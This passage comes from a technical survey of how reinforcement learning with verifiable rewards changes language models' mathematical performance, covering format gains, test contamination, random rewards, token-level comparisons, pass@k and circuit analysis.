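| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 |

By step 60, the model had gained 34 of its eventual 38 points, and nearly every response had a boxed answer. Donoway and colleagues predicted this kind of rapid early gain from their toy model of format learning. The last 4 points took 1,800 more steps, during which the share of responses with boxed answers fell slightly. Those 4 points are more likely than the first 34 to reflect better reasoning.

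The gain beyond format depended on the training problem. When Wang and colleagues reduced the wind problem to its last step, calculating the cube root of 2,048, training on that step alone gave 65.4% on MATH-500, the same score as training with the format reward. The full problem may have helped because the model had to set up a formula and carry a result from one step to the next.

Other models had less to gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct scored 73.4% on MATH-500 before one-problem training, about what the pretrained-only version scored after it, and the training added 1.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, rose from 40.8% to 45.8%.

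*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked even better. A single problem contains almost no chemistry, so most of what the model learned must have been a general way of answering.

### Longer answers and finished answers

Morris and colleagues suggest that their tiny adapters work by making answers longer. In their runs on harder problems, models with larger adapters tended to get higher rewards and produce longer responses. This is consistent with their suggestion, but they did not hold length fixed, so better reasoning could have caused both the higher rewards and the longer responses.

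Results from other models suggest that changes in response length don't explain the gains in general. Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train ten models that had only been pretrained, and tracked the average length of completed responses separately from the share of responses cut off at the token limit. Full training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.5% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 63.6% to 80.2% on MATH-500, while its completed responses stayed about the same length. Its overall average length changed, mainly because the share of unfinished responses changed. However, this model has a context window of only about 4,000 tokens, which left it little room to write longer responses.

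Qwen2.5-7B is closer to the 13-parameter case. Its responses became shorter when Zeng and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and the easiest MATH problems, and longer when they used harder problems. The adapter that reached 91% was trained only on GSM8K, so there is no strong reason to expect that its responses grew longer.

The one-problem runs suggest the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that responses to the training problem lengthened sharply only after about 1,300 steps, when the model already scored 72.2% on MATH-500.

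Length may still matter for some models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 as its average on six tests rose from 11.3% to 29.2%. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score also rose, from 21.2% to 75.0%, but much of its extra length was gibberish in several languages. Reports of average length should therefore include the share of responses that end normally.

### Test problems the model may have seen

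A model can also score well by recalling answers instead of working them out, if its pretraining data included the test problems and their solutions. Wu and colleagues checked for this by giving models only the first 60% of each problem, with no chat template, and asking for a continuation. The table shows how often each model reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
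|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. Llama reproduced 3.8% of the endings, which gives a rough idea of how many are easy to guess. Guessing can't explain Qwen's 54.6%, especially as that figure drops to zero on the two newest tests. Qwen's share of right answers also fell to 2% on LiveMathBench.

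Given only the first 80% of each question and no template, the same model answered 63.8% of MATH-500 correctly, slightly more than the 63.6% that Zeng and colleagues measured with complete questions and a chat template. This model's MATH-500 score therefore reflects recall as well as problem solving.

Contamination raises scores both before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't automatically create a gain. It can create one if the model fails to output some memorized answers before fine-tuning. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 100 test problems but, under a chat template, keeps generating text on 40 of them without giving an answer. Fine-tuning it to finish its responses would add 40 correct answers without improving its mathematical ability.

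Memorization probably doesn't explain all of Qwen2.5's gain. Zeng and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B from 25.7% to 38.6% on Minerva Math with full training, and the continuation test showed almost no sign of memorized problems on that benchmark. Wu and colleagues did not test on GSM8K, so the table provides no direct evidence about the 13-parameter result.

They also generated problems that no model could have seen. Their program builds random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Many answers are long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, so for training they used partial credit:

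reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The original adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model's answer is 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004, or about 0.80.

With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems of 5 and 10 steps. Its average reward eventually passed the untrained model's best-of-16 score, which counts only the best of 16 attempts at each problem. A formatting fault that spoils some attempts would rarely spoil all 16, so this is good evidence that training improved more than format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with accurate rewards but never passed its own best-of-16 score.

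### Random rewards

Some evidence about format comes from training with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether the answer is right. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, with no similar improvement in several other model families. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and saw clear gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

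One explanation is a side effect of clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes but still applies downward ones, so random pushes tend to bring the probability back into that range. Below 0.4, the reverse happens. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never helps push it back down. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time.

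Wu and colleagues add contamination to this explanation. They argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has seen many MATH-500 problems, so its most probable tokens tend to lead to the right answers, and clipping favours those tokens. On the generated arithmetic, random rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps that faded at 10. But long decimal calculations differ from MATH-500 in much more than being new to the model. Random rewards might fail on them because the model's usual method is too inaccurate, even if contamination plays no part.

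In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping. They derived a limit on the size of its effect and concluded that it gives no meaningful learning signal. Clipping does make outputs less varied, but in their experiments lower variety alone did not guarantee higher accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which counts against an explanation based only on Qwen-Math's exposure to the test. Some of their models were distilled (trained on another model's outputs), which may be why their Llama results differ from those of Wu and colleagues.

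Their own explanation is that misplaced rewards do less damage to a stronger model. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and a coin toss decides whether each is rewarded. If 12 are right, about 2 of the 4 wrong ones will be rewarded. If only 4 are right, about 6 of the 12 wrong ones will be. This is a better explanation of why random rewards needn't ruin a strong model than of why they improve one, since about half of the right answers also go unrewarded.

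In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of the attempts is enough to explain the gains. They used two published training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. One came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a curated mixture that included task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of attempts at generated word problems. The researchers assigned rewards by coin toss, then trained each checkpoint on each set using LoRA adapters, with 16 runs per combination.

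| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best of 16 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier checkpoint | earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| earlier checkpoint | later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| later checkpoint | earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| later checkpoint | later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one even when both learned from the same attempts and rewards. The quality of the attempts can't explain that difference, so it must come from what the later checkpoint had already learned. Because the problems were synthetic, memorized answers can't explain all of the gain.

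The averages are a better guide to what random rewards do than the 80%, which comes from the best of 16 runs. Runs in that row gained only 4.5 points on average, so most did little or nothing. Picking the best run by its accuracy also uses the correct answers, even though the training did not.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt. They replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve, but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised a somewhat later OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real held-out problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

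In the successful runs, the model can't have learned any mathematics from the questions or the rewards. Training must have made it more likely to follow the instruction, which covers both laying out the answer and working in steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two.

Some of the one-problem runs were nearly as uninformative. In one run, Wang and colleagues set the answer to the wind problem to a number so large that the model never produced it, so no attempt could earn a reward. MATH-500 accuracy still rose from 36.0% to 64.4%. The remaining training signal came mostly from an entropy bonus, a term that favours more varied output. Training with this bonus alone gave 63.4% after 20 steps, but further training turned the output into noise. Both scores are close to the 65.4% from the format reward. For this model, almost any small disturbance that broke the repetition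 seems to have been enough to produce a similar gain.

Random rewards don't always help, and on average they usually help less than accurate ones. Early OLMo-2 checkpoints barely improved with either kind. Somewhat later ones improved only with accurate rewards, and checkpoints from the curated stage could improve with both. Two checkpoints that each scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with accurate rewards, so they differed greatly in ways the initial score didn't measure. Mao and colleagues found a similar ordering with a form of supervised fine-tuning that masks the numbers, which suggests that the pattern doesn't require clipping or other details of GRPO. The same study also covers checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B.

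### How to split a gain

To measure how much of a gain comes from format, an experimenter has to improve the test conditions for both the untrained and trained models and see how much of the gap between them remains.

1. Try several prompts on a separate set of problems and keep the best one for each model. For a pretrained-only model, include prompts without a chat template.
2. Add worked examples, chosen in the same way. The one-problem experiments show that a poor example can lower the score.
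3. Accept a correct final answer anywhere in the response, and read a sample by hand to make sure that the checker doesn't credit numbers from intermediate steps.
4. Use greedy decoding for both models.
5. Give both models the same generous token limit, then adjust the instructions until their answers are about equally long. If the untrained model can't write useful longer answers, limit the trained model to the untrained one's usual length instead.
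6. Repeat the comparison on problems written after the base model's release.

The numbers below are invented results for a pretrained-only model and its trained version, each tested on 1,000 problems. Each row includes the improvements from the rows above it.

| Conditions | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, sampled answers, strict checker | 60 | 85 | 25 |
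| Best prompt | 68 | 86 | 18 |
| Worked examples | 72 | 86 | 14 |
| Lenient checker | 73 | 86 | 13 |
| Greedy decoding | 79 | 87 | 8 |
| Matched length | 81 | 87 | 6 |
| New problems | 70 | 74 | 4 |

The first three changes close 12 points of the 25-point gap, so the format gain is 48% of the total. Greedy decoding closes another 5 points and matching the length closes 2, which leaves 6 points that none of these changes could reproduce. Some of the 12 points may reflect a better method rather than a better layout.

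The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are applied. The lenient checker recovers only 1 point here because the better prompt already gets the untrained model to put its answer in the right place. If the checker had been applied first, it might have recovered 5 points. The total for the first three changes is therefore more reliable than the share given to any one of them.

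The drop from 6 points to 4 could also be luck. Suppose that on the 1,000 new problems the trained model solves 80 that the untrained model misses, and the untrained model solves 40 that the trained model misses. The gap is 40 problems, or 4 points, and its standard error is about √(80 + 40) / 1,000, or 1.1 points. The true gap therefore probably lies between 2 and 6 points. A 30-problem test such as AIME would be too small for a comparison this fine.

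Both models also score lower on the new problems, either because they had memorized some of the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Changing the names and numbers in the old problems gives a closer comparison, because the changed problems need the same steps but have different answers.

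## How the outputs differ before and after training

To find which of a model's choices training changed, which a benchmark score doesn't show, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same question and partial solution. They record each model's most likely next token, add one token to the shared text, and repeat. Both models need the same text because once two solutions differ by a word, their later words can't be compared position by position.

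### Few choices change

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairs of base and RLVR-trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on MATH-500. The base model wrote each solution by greedy decoding, and the researchers checked what the trained model would have written at every position. One of the trained models was trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO.

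| Base model and training | Changed, new choice in base model's top five (% of positions) | Changed, new choice outside top five (% of positions) | Average rank of new choice in base model | Entropy at changed positions, relative to unchanged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03 | 0.01 | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96 | 0.12 | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
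| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible tokens, which gives 0 when one token is certain, 0.69 when two are equally likely and 1.39 when four are. Training changes the output mostly where the base model's entropy was high, and there the trained model usually picks the token the base model ranked second. The selection explanation predicts this pattern.

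Akgül and colleagues write that they saw no new choices outside the base model's top five, but their table reports such choices at up to 0.12% of positions, or about one token in 830. These choices are very rare, but Akgül and colleagues can't dismiss them for that reason, because they also argue that a few rare tokens decide whether a solution succeeds.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied Qwen2.5-32B after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. At the positions that changed most, about 5% of the trained model's top choices had a probability below 1% in the base model, compared with almost none after ordinary GRPO. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning method that promoted tokens with a base probability below 0.1% more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. How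 strongly training favors tokens that were already likely in the base model therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

The base model may also rarely produce a solution even if it ranks every token in it highly. Suppose a solution needs the model's second choice at 30 points, and each of those choices has a probability of 0.3. The chance that the model samples all 30 is 0.3³⁰, or about 2 in 10 quadrillion. Its real chance of solving the problem is much higher because many different wordings can reach the same answer, but we can't calculate how much higher from the ranks of individual tokens.

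### Do those choices cause the gain?

Akgül and colleagues next generated text from the base model with greedy decoding, replacing its token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This "oracle" matched the trained model's accuracy exactly on all four pairs. They present this as evidence that the few changed tokens cause the whole gain.

The output matches the trained model's greedy solution token for token by construction. Where the two models agree, the next token is already the trained model's choice, and where they disagree, the researchers insert that choice. The output would match even if training had taught the model an entirely new method.

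The evidence comes from two other conditions. In one, the researchers replaced tokens at the same points with random picks from the base model's top 20, and accuracy was no better than the base model's. This shows that the choice of replacement matters, but the control is weak because a model's fifteenth choice is often nonsense. In the other, they used the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed there. This could have failed, because it left disagreements uncorrected where the base model was more confident. Using the trained model's choice at these positions, which made up 1.2 to 8.3% of tokens, matched the trained model's accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, came close with PPO, and recovered a substantial part of the gain on the other two pairs.

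Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a test that avoids the circularity by letting the output depart from what the trained model would write. They sampled from the base model except where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions, and used the trained model's top choice there. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

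| Condition | Correct attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same start, base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7 |
| Trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain. On MATH-500 they recovered 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, so the result isn't confined to Qwen. The third row is a better control than random tokens because it uses the base model's own most likely token at the same kind of position. That helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from the specific tokens the trained model chose.

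Opening with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain on its own, although the word contains no mathematics. The trained model nearly always began this way, which presumably leads into a more careful style that the base model can already write. The later substitutions were mostly ordinary words too. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and found that 75% of the text changes replaced one ordinary word with another and only 2% changed a number. The substitutions rarely corrected a calculation directly, but they changed what the base model wrote next, and solutions grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200.

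The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per solution, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model must be using such words in better places, and a list of the words it uses most often doesn't show what determines their placement.

Meng and colleagues substituted a limited number of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, then let the base model finish alone. With Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose steadily from 8% as they allowed more substitutions, and it matched the GRPO-trained model's 25% at an average of 38 per solution. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the whole gain. As in the 20-step illustration, a few better choices can make a long solution correct.

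### Copying the trained model into a small adapter

If the change in behaviour is so limited, a small adapter might be able to reproduce it. Akgül and colleagues tested this by distillation. They ran each trained model on 100 randomly chosen problems and recorded the probabilities of its top 64 candidates for every token. They then trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on the base model's attention matrices to reproduce those probabilities. The adapters had 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model and matched the accuracy of all four trained models on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

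On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO raised MATH-500 accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. A smaller, rank-8 adapter on only the matrix that produces each attention layer's output, with 688,000 trained parameters, reached 48.2%.

Even this adapter could store more than a million bits at the 2 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured, so its size doesn't rule out new learning. The small number of problems is stronger evidence against new learning, since 100 solutions are unlikely to teach much mathematics from scratch. But the 64 probabilities recorded for each token give the adapter far more guidance than a reward does. The experiment shows that a small adapter can represent the change, but it doesn't show whether a small adapter could have found it by trial and error.

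Akgül and colleagues then tried to produce the change without a trained model to copy. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, has the base model attempt each of 150 problems 20 times. It keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong attempts, and marks the tokens where the base model's entropy was high. It then trains a rank-32 adapter to make those tokens more likely in right attempts and less likely in wrong ones. A penalty at all other tokens keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

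This method is called "RL-free", but it weights each attempt with the same formula as GRPO. The main difference is that it doesn't repeatedly sample new attempts as the model improves. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2% for about $5 of computing. Two published models trained from the same base with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300.

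The prompt may have favoured ReasonMaxxer. Akgül and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 models with a plain prompt and no chat template, and trained their ReasonMaxxer adapters for that prompt. With the plain prompt, the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 70.6% on MATH-500, against 67.4% for ReasonMaxxer. Zeng and colleagues, who trained the SimpleRL-Zoo version, had measured 80.2% with a chat template. ReasonMaxxer's results therefore include some adaptation to the test format, and they don't show that it matches reinforcement learning when each is tested under its best conditions.

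Akgül and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B did better on MATH-500 when they trained it on wrong attempts as well as correct ones, scoring 50.2% rather than 39.8%. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found a similar gap of 8 to 11 points between GRPO and fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers to the same problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions might therefore narrow the gap between SFT and RLVR at 13 parameters without closing it.

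### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k at large k tests whether the base model could already solve a problem at all. To estimate pass@k, an experimenter samples n answers, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and training raises the success rate on one to 80% but lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%, but average pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

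Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern across Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, and the base models matched or overtook them at k in the tens or hundreds. The figures below come from training Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard competition problems, and testing it on 821 other problems from that set and on MATH-500.

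| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH pass@256 (%) | MATH-500 pass@1 (%) | MATH-500 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The MATH-500 differences at k = 256 are only a few problems. The final drop on Omni-MATH is about 43 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. In a separate test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved.

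Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high average probability to the trained model's solutions. They checked only two problems, and an average over a long solution can hide a crucial token with very low probability. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of 0.0001 changes their measure by only about 1%.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning corrected 29 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy answers on GSM8K. The base model had solved all 29 problems within 64 samples, and got them right on 23.5% of single attempts, so training didn't have to create the ability to solve them.

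### Problems that only the trained model solves

Later experiments show that RLVR can train a model to solve problems beyond its base model's reach, contrary to Yue and colleagues' conclusion that the base model sets the upper limit. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every problem in a family of synthetic programming puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

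The choice of training problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used problems near the limit of what each model could solve. Across five model settings, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. A model that fails 256 times may still be able to solve a problem, since one that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256. But if the gains were only luck, the trained models should also have failed about as many problems that the base models had solved. They left 350 problems unsolved, and the base models had solved only 38 of those, an imbalance too large for luck to explain.

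The total number of solved problems can hide gains on individual ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through ordinary RLVR. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number were no longer solved. This loss may also come from how the trained model samples. When Zhang and colleagues inserted choices from the trained Qwen3-4B into text written by the base model, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could still be due to chance.

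### Lucky guesses

Another objection is that pass@k gives the base model too much credit. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if a second language model also approved the reasoning. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

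That result depends on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and altered one number in the middle of each. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the intact ones. Many of a base model's errors are more obvious than one wrong number, so the judge may still catch cruder guesses, but its approval is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

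Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions by hand. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and for 5 of 6 similarly hard AIME problems. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's success on GSM8K. It could matter more on competition problems, but six problems are too few to tell.

### GRPO and SFT change different amounts

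The small number of changed tokens seems to be a feature of RLVR. Meng and colleagues found that SFT changed far more positions than DAPO in Qwen2.5-32B. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and SFT on the same school mathematics problems, using OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. SFT used solutions generated by DeepSeek R1.

| Test | Before (%) | GRPO (%) | SFT, one pass (%) | SFT, three passes (%) |
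|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| GSM8K | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

SFT moved the model's token probabilities further from their starting point than GRPO did, and it did more damage outside the target task. Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces old ones with new ones. But GRPO also did damage outside the target task, lowering the model's IFEval score by 21 points. The model had already been trained with RLVR, which may have left GRPO less to improve.

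The weights changed roughly 40 to 50 times as much under SFT as under GRPO. Rajani and colleagues set the learning rate 50 times higher for SFT, because GRPO became unstable at high rates and SFT achieved little at low ones. The learning rate could therefore account for most of the difference. The source of the solutions is another confound, as in the 13-parameter comparison.

With both methods, the matrices that control where attention goes changed most, but this doesn't make them the most important ones. Training only those matrices with SFT gave a MATH-500 accuracy of 34%, slightly below the starting score. In a different model, the adapter that Akgül and colleagues placed on the attention outputs worked well without changing those matrices.

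### The same token from a different computation

Suppose a base model completes "226 − 68 =" with 168 in 50% of attempts and 158 in 30%, and training makes 158 the top choice. Training may have strengthened rough rules that already favoured 158, or built a new way to handle borrowing. Either way, 158 would move from second place to first in a token comparison, and pass@k would show that the base model could already produce the right answer.

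Being in the top five means especially little for numbers. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, five candidates cover half of all digits, so a model that can't do the calculation will often have the right digit among them. Conversely, a token that is new after training doesn't necessarily reflect a new ability. "Alright" was a new opening for Qwen3-4B-Base, but the base model could continue from it without any training. To find out whether training changed the computation, researchers have to examine the components that produce the token.

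## What happens to the model's internal circuits

Researchers compare the circuits that produce an answer before and after training to learn whether an adapter strengthened an existing calculation or built a new one.

### How researchers find a circuit

The basic method, activation patching, replaces one component's output, as Nikankin and colleagues did on 226 − 68. It shows that a component matters, but not which other components use its output. Path patching also shows which components use the output, because it changes only what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects unchanged.

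Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave each path a score:

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

A path's score is the relative change in p, the probability of the correct answer, when that path is patched. If patching lowers p from 0.8 to 0.2, the path scores −0.75. The researchers first kept the attention heads whose direct paths to the output had the lowest scores. They then looked for the heads that fed those heads most strongly, working back towards the input.

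Every path needs its own run of the model, which is slow when there are many paths. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* therefore used EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients:

effect ≈ |(e_altered − e_original) · g|

The sender's activity is e_original on the real problem and e_altered on a changed one, such as the same numbers with a different operation. The gradient g measures how fast the loss changes as each component of that activity changes. If the activity changes by (2, −1) and g is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect on the loss is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. EAP-IG averages g over several points between the two activities because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when the full change affects the loss.

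After finding a circuit, researchers test it by running the model with everything outside the circuit switched off or set to an average value. The share of the model's performance that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so researchers can find one even in a model that gets most answers wrong.

### Heads that move numbers and neurons that produce answers

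Yu and Ananiadou found that the operands in the original Llama-7B reach the MLP layers that build the answer mainly through a few attention heads. They switched off each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn and tested it on two-digit arithmetic. Average accuracy fell by 10 points or more for only three heads, and by at most 2 points for 976.

The important attention heads specialize in particular arithmetic operations. Switching off one head in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Switching off one in layer 14 reduced accuracy on division from 51.4% to 13.8% but barely changed addition. The layer-17 head activates neurons in later layers that favour the right answer. On "3+5=", switching off this head reduced the activity of the neuron for "8" from 6.2 to about 1.

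More recent work describes how the numbers themselves are laid out. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Building on earlier findings, they describe the model as placing each number v on several circles at once, at the point

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

where T is the number of steps it takes to go once round the circle. With T = 10, the number 6 sits at 216° and 4 sits at 144°. The angles add up to 360°, which is the position of 10, 20 and every other multiple of ten. The circle with T = 10 therefore gives the last digit of the sum, the one with T = 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and circles with T = 20 or 50 narrow down its size. This fits the many rough rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, since in both accounts several partial descriptions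 together pick out one answer.

Llama-3.1-8B uses these decimal circles even for months, where a cycle of twelve would seem more natural. It computes 6 + 4 = 10 at about layer 18, then converts the 10 to October.

### An old circuit that works better

Prakash and colleagues studied how fine-tuning on arithmetic affects a different skill, keeping track of which object is in which box. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and the model has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% of these right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

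The circuit in Llama-7B has 72 attention heads. Some locate the position of the box in the question, others pass that position on, and the last group retrieves the object there. Prakash and colleagues tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned models. They set all the other heads to their average output and left the MLP layers in place.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Whole model (%) | Original 72 heads (%) |
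|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% at most, so the original circuit survived. But the original heads account for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic-trained models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all the original ones. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones, so the researchers describe fine-tuning as enhancing the mechanism rather than replacing it.

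They also introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies a component's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model while both process the same text. Copying the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those outputs already contain the answer, such as "apple", computed by the fine-tuned model. The heads that pass on the position provide a better test because their outputs don't contain the object's name. Copying those outputs also raised accuracy substantially, though not to the level of the fine-tuned models. Both results also show that the two models still encode this information in much the same way, since otherwise the base model could not have used the copied outputs.

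The box-tracking task limits what we can conclude about arithmetic adapters. Nobody trained these models to track boxes, and Llama-7B already scored far above the 14% it would get by guessing, so we would expect training to improve an existing circuit.

### The same parts with different connections

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* tried to avoid this problem by using mathematical tasks that the base model was bad at. The main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small pretrained-only model, to give answers without intermediate steps. The smallest adapter in the table, at rank 2, has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model.

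| Task | Before (%) | LoRA, rank 2 (%) | LoRA, rank 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9 | 94.4 | 97.4 |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
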